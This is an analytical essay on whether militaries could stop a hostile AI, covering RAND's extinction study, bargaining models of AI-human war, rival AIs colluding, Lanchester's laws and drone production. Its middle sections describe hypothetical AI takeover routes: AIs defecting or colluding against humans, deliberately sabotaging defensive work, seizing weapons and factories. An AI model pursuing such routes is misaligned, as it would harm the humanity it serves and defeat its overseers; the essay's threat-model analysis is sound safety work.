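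Armed forces can also adopt AI quickly when they want it, as the US military did with Maven. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about slow adoption and their claim that people can control an AI well enough without giving it the right goals. If either criticism is correct, people may give an AI much of the power it lacks.

### What an AI needs from people

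An AI also needs electricity, working computers and replacement parts, and at present people provide all of them. Lee argues in Understanding AI that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would quickly stop working, and so would any superintelligence connected to it. Large staffs constantly repair these services, even though they look automatic to customers. When Lee wrote, few robots, if any, could fix an overhead power line or replace a failing server, and people had to repair the robots too.

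An AI that lost its human workers would face an electricity shortage almost at once and, if it survived that, a slow loss of computing power. Without operators and fuel deliveries, many power stations would stop within days or weeks. If 10 percent of the AI's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about six and a half years. Making new chips would be very hard, because a single factory costs billions of dollars and relies on specialised suppliers.

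A small AI might keep running for years after the grid failed. On Karnofsky's figures and current hardware, each copy uses roughly 100 watts, so 3,000 copies would need 300 kilowatts. Solar panels covering about the area of a football pitch could supply this on average, with batteries for the night. But the AI would have no industry to support it and would struggle to find and defeat the people who remained.

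An AI that depends on people has a strong reason not to kill everyone while it still needs them, but that dependence does much less to prevent conquest. Kings depended on farmers for food and still ruled them. An AI could keep engineers alive and order them to work. The engineers could go on strike, but they and their families would need the same electricity as the AI, and a data centre with its own generators might hold out longer than a city without running water. The engineers' bargaining power would also shrink as robots became able to do their jobs.

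### RAND's study of extinction

Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, examined the most extreme outcome, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American, they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked what an AI would have to do to kill every human using nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate, but not whether it would have that goal.

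They reached a different conclusion for each route:

- Nuclear weapons: they found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive.
- Pathogens: they couldn't determine whether extinction was likely, and couldn't rule it out. One major obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.
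- Climate: they judged that deliberate heating could in principle make Earth uninhabitable, though it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

The climate result is more worrying than Vermeer's overall message suggests. The RAND report calls it a "potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The report also acknowledges that a capable enemy might combine several methods, and that a society that had already collapsed would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. Vermeer concludes that causing extinction would be immensely challenging, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it.

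The team also concluded that an AI's attempt would fail if it lacked any one of the four requirements on Vermeer's list, which range from wanting human extinction to surviving without human support. Defenders would therefore have to deny it only one. However, a single advance could help an AI meet several requirements. Better general-purpose robots, for example, would give it more control over physical systems and make it less dependent on people.

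The RAND study counts an AI as successful only if it causes human extinction, so it doesn't show whether an AI could defeat an army. An AI that launched every nuclear weapon could destroy most of the world's major military bases and many of its governments without meeting that standard. In the study, humanity survives mainly because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. Those reasons provide very little evidence about whether missiles, troops or minefields would work.

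### The reply to RAND

The Existential Risk Observatory's reply focuses on this gap. It argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule, and instead show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population of 9 million, and led the country to surrender.

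The example shows that an attacker may need to kill few people, but the attacker may still need to have a lot of force. Germany had already invaded the Netherlands, and the Dutch surrendered because of what it could do next, such as bombing other cities. A hostile AI would need a similarly credible threat, and Lee argues that governments would notice it assembling one.

The Observatory also criticises RAND for considering only three methods, since a superintelligence might think of others. This is a fair reason not to treat the study as proof of safety, but no study could fully answer the objection, because there could always be a method nobody had considered.

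The Observatory's best argument is still that an AI in control needn't hurry. It says the AI would have billions of years, but the AI would need far fewer. If an AI in power had a 1 percent chance of losing control each year, it would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. An AI that needed only ten years to cause extinction wouldn't need anything like permanent control.

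Those years would also weaken the dependence argument. After winning, the AI could order people to build the robots and power stations that would eventually let it survive without them, so it wouldn't have to meet all four of RAND's requirements when fighting began.

RAND and the Observatory mean different things by "stopping" an AI. RAND asks whether humans would survive. The Observatory asks whether they would keep control of government, since it thinks humans have lost once they can no longer make and enforce binding decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also focus mainly on whether human institutions stay in charge. Lee's standard is closest to control of territory, because he wants people to keep hold of power plants, factories and weapons. He doesn't require anyone to switch off every hostile AI, and thinks limiting the harm they do would be easier than preventing them from existing.

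RAND and the Observatory could therefore both be right, because it may be extremely hard for an AI to kill everyone but much easier for it to take power. The Observatory's standard is more relevant to armed defence, since armies exist largely to keep a country in control of its own government and territory. But the Observatory's argument about time starts after the AI has taken control, and RAND's study doesn't test whether an AI could get that far.

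## The case that it depends on timing, allies and other AIs

Karnofsky and Lee disagree about who would win, but both mostly picture people on one side and AIs on the other. A real war would probably have people and AIs on both sides. A hostile AI would have human helpers and might have a government behind it, much as the conquistadors had local allies. Its opponents would use AIs to search for targets, check software and run factories. If so, whether armies could stop a highly capable AI depends on who joins which side and how long each has had to prepare.

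The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that most wars today are civil wars. He thinks AIs might fight one inside an existing country, and worries most about countries with weak institutions. If the AIs won, they would control a state. Karnofsky's Cold Takes post mentions a less violent route, in which AIs make a deal with a government and it helps them defend a piece of territory. In either case, an army would protect the AIs' servers, so closing them could require an invasion, whereas police can close a rented server hall in their own city.

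### Whether rival AIs would keep each other in check

The balance-of-power argument is that if many companies and governments have capable AIs, any AI that attacks will face all the others. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, defended a version of it in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a superintelligence kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in the scenario while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then. The defences don't have to work perfectly, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, and a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

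Buterin sets three conditions for defence to work. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and the hostile AI must not control all of them. The hostile AI must also be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody prepares. He is more hopeful than most security experts about defending against hacking, because developers could use the same bug-finding AIs as attackers and fix the flaws before releasing their software. But he accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead.

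Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, feared that the defenders' AIs would lose if they were six months behind. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson, replying in the same discussion, thought a six-month delay would be fine because building large-scale physical infrastructure would take years anyway.

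Slow construction helps the defenders less than Davidson suggests. Suppose each side needs two years to turn new designs into weapons, and the defenders start six months late. The attacker then gets its new weapons six months before the defenders get theirs. If its factories make 10,000 drones a month, it will have 60,000 by the time the first new defensive weapons arrive. That may be too few to beat existing armies, but with bigger factories the attacker could build enough to win in the same six months.

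Karnofsky rejects the balance-of-power argument for a different reason. He thinks the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans, so having many AIs doesn't help people if the AIs would rather side with one another. Even if only some of them changed sides, that could be enough. Suppose a hostile AI controls 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and the defenders control 80 percent. If the AIs running on half of the defenders' share defected, the hostile side would control 60 percent.

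Lukas Finnveden similarly argued, in reply to Davidson, that several superintelligences, none of them loyal to people, would probably join forces against humanity and divide the gains. A commenter called GideonF doubted this, because three AIs that won together might each get a third of the future's resources, while one of them might get 80 percent by helping humans defeat the other two. Thane Ruthenis objected that people couldn't enforce such a deal and that the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. This is a serious problem for humans, but the AIs might also have trouble trusting each other, unless they can check one another's intentions much better than people can.

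The defenders could also lose without open defection. Abram Demski pointed out that AIs would be developing the defences and could deliberately do the work badly. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list the 50 most promising defensive projects, then checking whether the AI's own list left out a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that a company's staff would ever agree that such an omission proved bad intent.

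The balance-of-power argument therefore holds if at least one AI close to the most capable works honestly for the defenders, and if they use its advice to build equipment before the attack. Karnofsky's reply holds if enough of the strongest AIs have goals that conflict with people's, can agree on a plan without alerting anyone, and expect to gain more from working with one another than from a deal with humans. Having many developers may not prevent this. Demski noted that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data, so the AIs could all go wrong in the same way. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs, which might find it harder to coordinate.

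Loyal AIs would help the defenders most if AI strengthened defence more than attack. The political scientist James Fearon guesses that it would, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), because attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves, which gets more dangerous as sensors and weapons improve. He also argues that even a state with superintelligence couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed one, because it could never be confident of destroying every warhead first. But Fearon is writing about states, and says he has no considered view on AIs acting on their own. His nuclear argument may not apply to a hostile AI, because deterrence usually works by threatening an enemy's cities and the AI might not have any.

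### Why two sides normally prefer a deal

Two sides that could badly hurt each other might not fight at all. Goldstein applies a bargaining model of war that Fearon published in 1995. An AI and humanity disagree about how to divide resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the war destroys a fraction d of it. If the AI's chance of winning is p, fighting is worth

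- p(1 − d) to the AI,
- (1 − p)(1 − d) to humanity.

The two sides' expected shares from war add up to 1 − d, which is less than the 1 they could share in peace. The AI should accept any share above p(1 − d), and humanity should let it have any share below 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The gap between these limits is d, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. For example, if each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, both should prefer any deal that gives the AI between 40 and 60 percent to war.

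In this model, defences are useful even if they would probably fail. If a war would still destroy 20 percent of what is at stake, weapons that raise humanity's chance of winning from 10 to 30 percent also raise the smallest share it should accept rather than fight, from 8 to 24 percent.

Goldstein limits the model to AIs about as powerful as people. A much stronger AI would lose almost nothing by fighting, just as people lose almost nothing by stepping on an anthill. If the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy 1 percent of the resources, humanity could hope for a deal giving it at most about 2 percent of the resources.

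A deal also requires the two sides to roughly agree on the AI's chance of winning. Suppose the AI puts its chance at 60 percent, humans put it at 10 percent, and fighting would destroy 20 percent of the resources. The AI then wants at least 48 percent of the resources and humans want at least 72 percent, which adds up to 120 percent. In general, a deal can exist only if the AI's estimate of its chance is no more than d/(1 − d) above the humans' estimate, where d is the share of resources destroyed. Here the limit is 25 percentage points, and the estimates are 50 points apart.

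Goldstein expects large disagreements about who would win a war between humans and an AI, because benchmark scores don't translate into chances of victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and both sides would have reasons to bluff. He also suspects that many people would treat the AI's defeat as certain and see no need to bargain.

A war with an AI might be hard to limit. Human armies sometimes spare each other's cities because each side has cities to lose, but an AI may have no civilians, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side scores 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it scores 0 and its opponent scores 0.3, so each side should limit the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

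### When the weaker side gains by fighting early

A deal between humanity and an AI can fail even when both sides agree about the odds of winning a war, because one side may be getting stronger. Suppose the world will produce 100 units of wealth a year for ten years, and a war would destroy 20 percent of the wealth still to come. Humanity starts with a 40 percent chance of beating the AI, and that chance halves each year.

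| War begins in | Humanity's chance | Wealth still to come | Value of fighting to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40% | 1,000 | 320 |
| Year 2 | 20% | 900 | 144 |
| Year 3 | 10% | 800 | 64 |

In year 1, fighting is worth 480 units to the AI and 320 to humanity. If the AI promised humanity 40 units a year, humanity would get 400 and the AI 600, so both would do better than by fighting. But humanity can't rely on the promise, because in year 2 the AI could cut the payment to 16 units a year and humanity would gain nothing by going to war over it. Even if the AI handed over all 100 units in year 1, humanity could count on only 244 in total, which is less than it would get by fighting at once. So humanity does best by attacking in year 1, although it will probably lose. Goldstein notes that the stronger side may expect this attack and strike first.

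A slower change could make peace possible. If humanity's chance of winning fell only from 40 to 38 percent, fighting in year 2 would still be worth about 274, and the AI could prevent a war by giving humanity 47 units in year 1. If the chance fell to 30 percent or lower in a single year, no transfer would be large enough. Goldstein thinks sudden shifts are likely with AI, because new abilities can appear abruptly and AIs may speed up their own improvement. He also thinks the two sides would struggle to agree on an off switch, since an AI that accepted one would be weaker in every later negotiation.

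The example gives governments a reason to act against a hostile AI while they still have a chance of stopping it. But they would have to know that this chance was falling, and they might have no reliable way to measure it.

### RAND's AGI Rideout strategy

States could feel the same pressure to attack each other if one expected a rival to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do a broad range of important tasks better than people. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand the transition to AGI rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This would involve making the US AI industry more resilient and developing countermeasures to rivals' fast-changing AI-enabled weapons.

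Karl Mueller had already described the protective side of such a policy in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. It includes active defences, concealment, hardening and spare capacity. Most of the cost comes up front, and an attacker can still target whichever weak points remain.

Frelinger and Mueller recommend their approach "regardless of the course" that progress towards AGI takes, but it would clearly work better if progress were gradual, because countermeasures take time to build. In his 2025 chapter, Mueller expected no AGI before the 2030s, and thought economies and armies would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects. He openly assumes gradual progress, expecting superintelligence to emerge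 through "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique of the Rideout strategy, objects that riding out the transition might only postpone defeat if AI rapidly improved itself. This is a fair objection. In the bargaining example, if humanity spent a year building a countermeasure to the AI of year 1, humanity's chance of winning would fall from 40 to 20 percent in that time, and the countermeasure might be out of date when it was finished.

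The strategy is also about rival states. Mueller's chapter sets aside the possibility of AIs starting wars on their own, which he considered unlikely and avoidable in the near term. Much of the preparation, such as backup power and better ways to stop drones, would still help against a hostile AI. But hardened, hidden data centres would be a serious problem if the AI were running inside them.

RAND has studied that kind of enemy more directly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises built around a "robot insurgency". Participants thought a successful response would depend on preparations made before the crisis, and they prioritised rapid AI and cyber analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan.

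### Where the three views part

Military evidence can't show whether the defenders' AIs would stay loyal, because that depends on how people train and monitor them. It can help with the other main points of disagreement:

1. Whether an AI could get enough weapons to beat forces that start with far more, or could make up for small numbers with better quality.
2. Whether air defences could keep stopping large numbers of drones and missiles without running out of interceptors or money.
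3. Whether troops, mines and fortifications could hold land and ports against uncrewed forces.
4. Whether an AI could find what the defenders hide, conceal what it owns, and act before human commanders respond.
5. Whether people could find and shut down enough of its computers.
6. Whether they could stop it from taking over the weapons, factories and power stations they already have.
7. Whether past victories by small, better-equipped forces are a good guide to a war with an AI.

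## Numbers, quality and who can build more weapons

A hostile AI would probably start a war with far fewer weapons than the world's armies have. It could compensate by designing better ones, using them more cleverly, or building and seizing more until it was no longer outnumbered. How much each would help depends on how numbers and quality combine in battle. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, and M. Osipov, writing in Russia, independently worked this out mathematically during the First World War.

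### Why numbers count twice

Suppose that A weapons on one side fight B weapons on the other. Each weapon on the first side destroys α enemy weapons per hour, and each weapon on the second side destroys β. If every weapon can shoot at any enemy, each side's losses depend only on how many weapons the other side still has:

- dA/dt = −βB
- dB/dt = −αA

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A changes. During the fight, αA² and βB² fall at the same rate, 2αβAB, so the difference between them stays constant until one side has nothing left. The side that starts with the larger of the two quantities wins. Fighting strength therefore grows with the square of numbers but only in proportion to the quality of each weapon, a result known as the *Lanchester square law*.

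Numbers are squared because doubling a force doubles the shots it fires and halves the enemy fire each of its weapons receives. A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs weapons nine times as good, and one outnumbered ten to one needs them a hundred times as good.

The equations assume that all the weapons are in range from the start, that they aim at individual targets and move on after each kill, and that nobody runs out of ammunition or receives reinforcements. If the two sides instead fire blindly into an area, a crowded area produces more hits, so losses also depend on the number of targets:

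- dA/dt = −βAB
- dB/dt = −αAB

Now αA − βB stays constant, which gives Lanchester's *linear law*. The same law applies to hand-to-hand fighting in a narrow pass, where each soldier fights one opponent and the rest wait their turn. Under the linear law, a side outnumbered three to one needs weapons only three times as good.

### RAND's 300 aircraft against 950

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and six RAND colleagues (2026) used the square law to ask whether AI would favour quantity or quality. In their example, as described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, 300 autonomous fighters face 950 cheaper aircraft, and each fighter is nine times as lethal as each of its opponents. The better force has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the larger force has a strength of 950² = 902,500. The larger force wins with about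 304 aircraft left, which is the square root of the difference.

According to ScienceBlog, the better jets can shoot down nine enemy aircraft for each one they lose. That ratio holds only when the two sides have equal numbers. When 300 of the better jets face 950 enemy aircraft, they start by shooting down about 2.8 for each one they lose (9 × 300/950), and the ratio gets worse as their numbers fall. By the end of the battle, they have shot down 646 aircraft and lost all 300 of their own.

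The 9-to-1 figure is the RAND team's rough estimate of the advantage that Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had in 1945 over the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. Three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to cancel it. But *The Coming of the German Jets*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that American fighters already outnumbered German ones by six or eight to one in April 1944. If Germany had replaced every fighter with a jet, each jet would have needed to be 36 to 64 times as lethal as a Mustang to offset those numbers.

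The RAND team thinks the Me 262's ninefold advantage is probably about as large as any side can get against a sophisticated opponent of similar standing. If ninefold is the limit, better weapons can't save a force outnumbered ten to one, including an AI's. But the estimate is about rival states, which spy on each other and copy what works. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner expect a superintelligence to produce weapons that its opponents couldn't copy in time, and evidence from a 1945 fighter can't show whether they are right. Even under the square law, a force with weapons 10,000 times as lethal would beat one nearly 100 times as large.

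Robotic aircraft also make it cheaper to field a larger force. Armies that relied on numbers used to have to outspend opponents with better weapons. The RAND team estimates that a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 robotic aircraft cost as much as about 202 crewed ones. For the price of 300 crewed aircraft, an air force could buy 1,410 robotic ones, which would overcome a ninefold disadvantage in quality with almost 1,100 left.

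That calculation applies a 1945 jet's advantage to a modern jet's price, so it is only an illustration. It also leaves out missiles, radars and airfields. Robotic aircraft, however, need no cockpit, life support or pilot training, and an air force can store them for years, as it does missiles.

By contrast, the US defence department planned to buy 86 fighters in fiscal year 2025, 72 percent fewer than it bought in 1985, according to *Updating Augustine's Law*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Under the square law, each aircraft bought in 2025 would have to be almost 13 times as lethal as one bought in 1985 for the two years' purchases to have equal strength. An AI that could build cheap aircraft in large numbers would be fighting air forces that had become very small.

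### How a smaller force can still win

The 950 aircraft in RAND's example are only 50 above the break-even point, so fairly small changes reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| No change | the 950 | 304 |
| The 300 destroy 100 aircraft on the ground before the battle | the 300 | 99 |
| The 950 arrive in two equal groups | the 300 | about 200 |
| The 300 are half as easy to hit | the 300 | about 200 |
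| The linear law applies | the 300 | 194 |
| Strength grows with numbers to the power of 1.5 | the 300 | 156 |

Some military analysts use the power of 1.5 as a compromise, because real battles have features of both laws. On that assumption, a side with a ninefold disadvantage in quality needs about 1,300 aircraft to match 300. ScienceBlog's claim that the cheaper force wins "every time" is therefore much too strong. In records of battles since 1600, the ratio of the two sides' numbers has also been a poor predictor of who won.

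Better tactics work mainly by breaking the square law's assumptions. If the 950 aircraft arrive in two equal groups, the 300 fight only 475 at a time. The smaller force has about 255 aircraft left after beating the first group and about 200 after beating the second. The world's armed forces are divided among nearly 200 countries, and most of their weapons are far from any given battle. An AI that could fight these forces one at a time would not have to match their combined strength. Human allies would need to bring their forces together faster than the AI could defeat them separately.

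Numbers also lose their value if the larger side can't find or hit its enemy. In the equations, β is then close to zero, so adding more weapons changes almost nothing. A million attack drones are useless against a rented server hall that nobody has identified. This could help either side, since an AI's weapons would be just as useless against human forces it couldn't find.

But the equations can also overstate the value of quality, because they leave out ammunition. Navy Matters' *RAND Air Combat Report* (2014) describes an earlier RAND exercise about a war over Taiwan, in which every long-range US shot destroyed a Chinese aircraft and no Chinese shot ever hit. By Lanchester's equations, the US side couldn't lose. In the exercise, China still overwhelmed it with numbers, because the United States could keep too few aircraft in the fight. A fighter that carries eight missiles can shoot down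 at most eight aircraft before it has to land and reload, however good its missiles are. The exercise deliberately used absurd assumptions to make a point about numbers, so it doesn't predict how such a war would go. But an AI with a few hundred brilliant weapons would also be limited by how much ammunition they could carry.

### Which side benefits

The square law favours the side that can build more weapons, which at the start of a war would probably be humanity. If an AI had 5,000 drones and armies could bring 100,000 to the same battle, each of the AI's drones would have to be 400 times as effective for the two sides to fight evenly. This is a reason to doubt scenarios in which an AI wins with a small number of very advanced weapons.

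Captured weapons are also very valuable in this model, because strength grows with the square of numbers. If an AI takes control of 400 of an army's 1,000 drones, the army's strength falls from 1,000,000 to 360,000, while the AI's rises from zero to 160,000. To match the army, the AI then needs drones only 2.25 times as good, which better software alone might achieve. If it took 500, the two sides would be equal with drones of the same quality.

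An AI with its own large factories would benefit from the square law just as armies do now. It could make cheap, disposable weapons and wouldn't need exotic ones. An army needs a trained pilot for most of its small drones, but an AI could copy a pilot program at almost no cost. Karnofsky's argument, which assumes AIs no cleverer than people, fits this situation well. The AIs would win by outproducing their opponents, if they could get the factories first.

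### How many drones factories make

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of how quickly people can expand weapons production. Most of the drones Ukraine makes are FPV (first-person-view) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated in a November 2026 interview with RBC-Ukraine that the country would make 8 to 9 million of them that year (*Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). His estimate excludes bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors. In July, President Zelensky said Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year in total, and he wants to reach 20 million with foreign help (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

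At the end of 2023, Ukraine planned to make about 1 million drones in 2024. If it met that plan, production has since doubled roughly every eight months. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports similarly fast growth in government purchases. The defence ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and signed contracts for 5.5 times as many. These figures cover one buyer, so they don't measure national production.

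RBC-Ukraine also cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026. Ukraine's General Staff says Russia's plan is about 3 million higher than its 2025 output. Together, Russia and Ukraine would make around 16 million FPV drones in 2026.

Long-range attack drones are bigger and more expensive, and factories make far fewer of them. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russia has ordered over 100,000 for 2026 and thinks the aim is to exhaust Ukraine's air defences (Katola, 2026, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*). RBC-Ukraine's *Скільки ударних дронів Росія планує виробити у серпні* reports a Russian plan to make 11,000 strike drones in August alone, which is consistent with that estimate. Ukraine made about 300 long-range drones a day in August, a rate of about 110,000 a year, and wants to make 1,000 a day, according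 to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

Nearly all of these figures come from Ukrainian officials or media, who have reasons to advertise their own output and to warn about Russia's. Estimates can also differ a lot. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* puts Russia's monthly output of Geran-4 and Geran-5 jet-powered drones at 3,000, while the same outlet's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* puts it at 2,000.

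The United States makes far fewer small military drones. In November 2025, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said the US Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least 1 million within two or three years. No reliable public total exists for China's military drones. But Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones, so China could probably produce more than Ukraine and Russia combined if it converted those factories.

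Annual production differs from the number of weapons available when a war starts, because armies at war use up drones almost as fast as they receive them. UNITED24 Media reports that Russia holds about 10,000 piston-engine attack drones in reserve, less than a month's output at the rate planned for August. An AI that saved its weapons and attacked by surprise would at first face these small reserves, and the millions of drones due later in the year wouldn't help much in the first week.

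### Parts, materials and robots

Lee's argument that small secret workshops can't equip an army is weaker for drones than for tanks. Ukrainians have assembled huge numbers of FPV drones in small workshops, often by hand. But these workshops depend on much larger factories elsewhere. An ordinary FPV drone has four electric motors, so Ukraine needs over 30 million motors a year, as well as batteries, cameras, radios and chips. China produces most of the world's small motors and batteries, and about 90 percent of its strongest permanent magnets.

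An AI could hide its assembly lines more easily than its orders for parts. Ten thousand drones need 40,000 motors, which might pass as an order from a toy company, but only a few suppliers could fill an order for the 40 million motors that ten million drones need. Governments could restrict sales of such parts, but this would also disrupt their own drone industries unless they had stockpiles or other suppliers.

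Larger drones need materials that are less common. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan. The plant could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output of Shahed-type attack drones by 78 percent by 2029. These figures imply a starting output of about 36,000 drones a year, well below Russia's 2026 order, so the percentage is probably out of date. The timing is more informative, because even a wartime government with a large state industrial company expects to wait until 2029 for the full benefit of one materials plant.

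An AI would also need robots to replace human workers. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China. About 4.7 million were in use worldwide, while hundreds of millions of people work in manufacturing. Robots do much of the welding and painting in car plants, and a few factories run for long periods with nobody on the floor. But people still repair the machines, deliver materials and build new factories. An AI could direct these workers instead, as long as they were willing or didn't know what they were making.

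### How fast an AI's industry could grow

Forecasts of rapid growth rest on the idea that robot factories could build more robot factories. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that AI could first raise physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers, and that robots would then replace those workers. They think such an industry could copy itself about once a year with existing physical technology. Aschenbrenner's forecast includes this pace. He thinks economic growth could reach 30 percent a year or more, and that several doublings a year are quite possible.

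The square law gives a rough way to work out how long an AI would need to catch up. Suppose human factories make R times as many weapons as the AI's, each AI weapon is q times as lethal, and the two sides' output doubles a and h times a year respectively. The AI needs only 1/√q as many weapons as its opponents, so its yearly output matches theirs in strength after

T = log₂(R/√q) / (a − h) years.

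An AI whose hidden workshops make 10,000 drones a year would need about nine years to catch up with Ukraine and Russia, which together make 16 million FPV drones a year. This assumes that its drones are nine times as lethal, its output doubles every year and human output stays the same. Under the same assumptions, an AI that began with control of a manufacturer making a million drones a year would need about two years and five months. The ninefold advantage in quality saves only 19 months in either case, while starting with the manufacturer saves more than six years.

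But human output would probably not stay the same. If it doubled every eight months, as Ukraine's seems to have done since 2024, an AI that doubled its output once a year would fall further behind. Neither side could grow that fast for long. The calculation also compares total production, while an AI might need to match only the forces within reach.

Past wars offer some evidence that weapons production can grow quickly. *The Production Record*, a history of US aircraft manufacturing in the Second World War, reports that American factories made about 13,000 aircraft in 1940, less than half of them military, and that by 1944 they were making more than 96,000 military aircraft a year, after changing from handwork to mass production. Military output therefore grew about fifteenfold in four years, or nearly doubled each year, without robots or AI.

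But the United States was diverting workers, machines and metal from an enormous civilian economy, which can make one industry grow very quickly while the whole economy grows slowly. Hadshar and Davidson's self-copying factories would have to expand everything at once, including mines, refineries, power stations and machine-tool plants. A delay in any of these would hold back the rest, and a new mine often takes more than ten years to open. An AI could buy or recycle metal for a while, but its suppliers could then cut it off.

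An AI that controlled a government or a major industrial company could divert existing production, as the United States did, but mass-producing a new weapon would still take time. UNITED24 Media reports that Russia took about two and a half years to go from experimental jet drones to making thousands a month, even with a state's money and factories. That would use up most of the one-to-three-year lead that Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive. An AI might halve the delay with better engineering and fewer failed prototypes, which would make a three-year lead very dangerous, though a one-year lead would still be too short.

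The AI's factories would also be targets. If its output doubled every year, destroying half of them would set it back only one year, but destroying 99 percent would set it back more than six and a half. Defenders would therefore gain far more from finding and destroying nearly all of the factories than from bombing the few that were easy to see.

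## Air defences against drones and missiles

Most weapons an AI built or seized would have to fly past air defences before they could hit anything important. Armies layer these defences so that a weapon that escapes one system still has to get past others. *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026) calls Israel's layered defence the most capable in the world. Its Arrow-3 interceptors hit ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, and its Arrow-2 interceptors hit them at lower altitudes. David's Sling covers the middle layer and Iron Dome the shortest ranges. Ukraine's layers are more improvised. *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) lists fighter jets, helicopters, missile batteries, mobile gun crews, drone pilots and jammers.

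If three layers each stop 70 percent of the weapons that reach them, only 2.7 percent get past all three (0.3³ = 0.027). In practice, more weapons usually get through, because several layers may depend on the same radar. During the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian forces struck an early-warning radar in Qatar worth about $1.1 billion. They also hit a radar in Jordan of the type that guides THAAD, a US Army interceptor that stops ballistic missiles farther away and higher up than the Patriot can. Cicurel thinks drones probably reached several such sites because radars built to watch high altitudes can't reliably detect anything flying low.

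A layered defence can run out of time, interceptors or money, and a shortage of one often causes a shortage of another.

### Time

An Iranian ballistic missile takes three to ten minutes to reach Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Cicurel, and 12 to 15 minutes to reach Israel. In that time, crews have to find the missile, make sure it is hostile and fire, often with friendly aircraft nearby. On 1 March 2026, under very heavy Iranian fire, Kuwaiti crews shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake.

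Drones fly more slowly than missiles, but the guns that shoot at them have short ranges. A gun that reaches 2 kilometres has 40 seconds to hit a drone approaching at 180 kilometres an hour, and about 14 seconds if the drone flies at 500. If each drone takes seven seconds of firing to shoot down, the crew can stop five slow drones or two fast ones.

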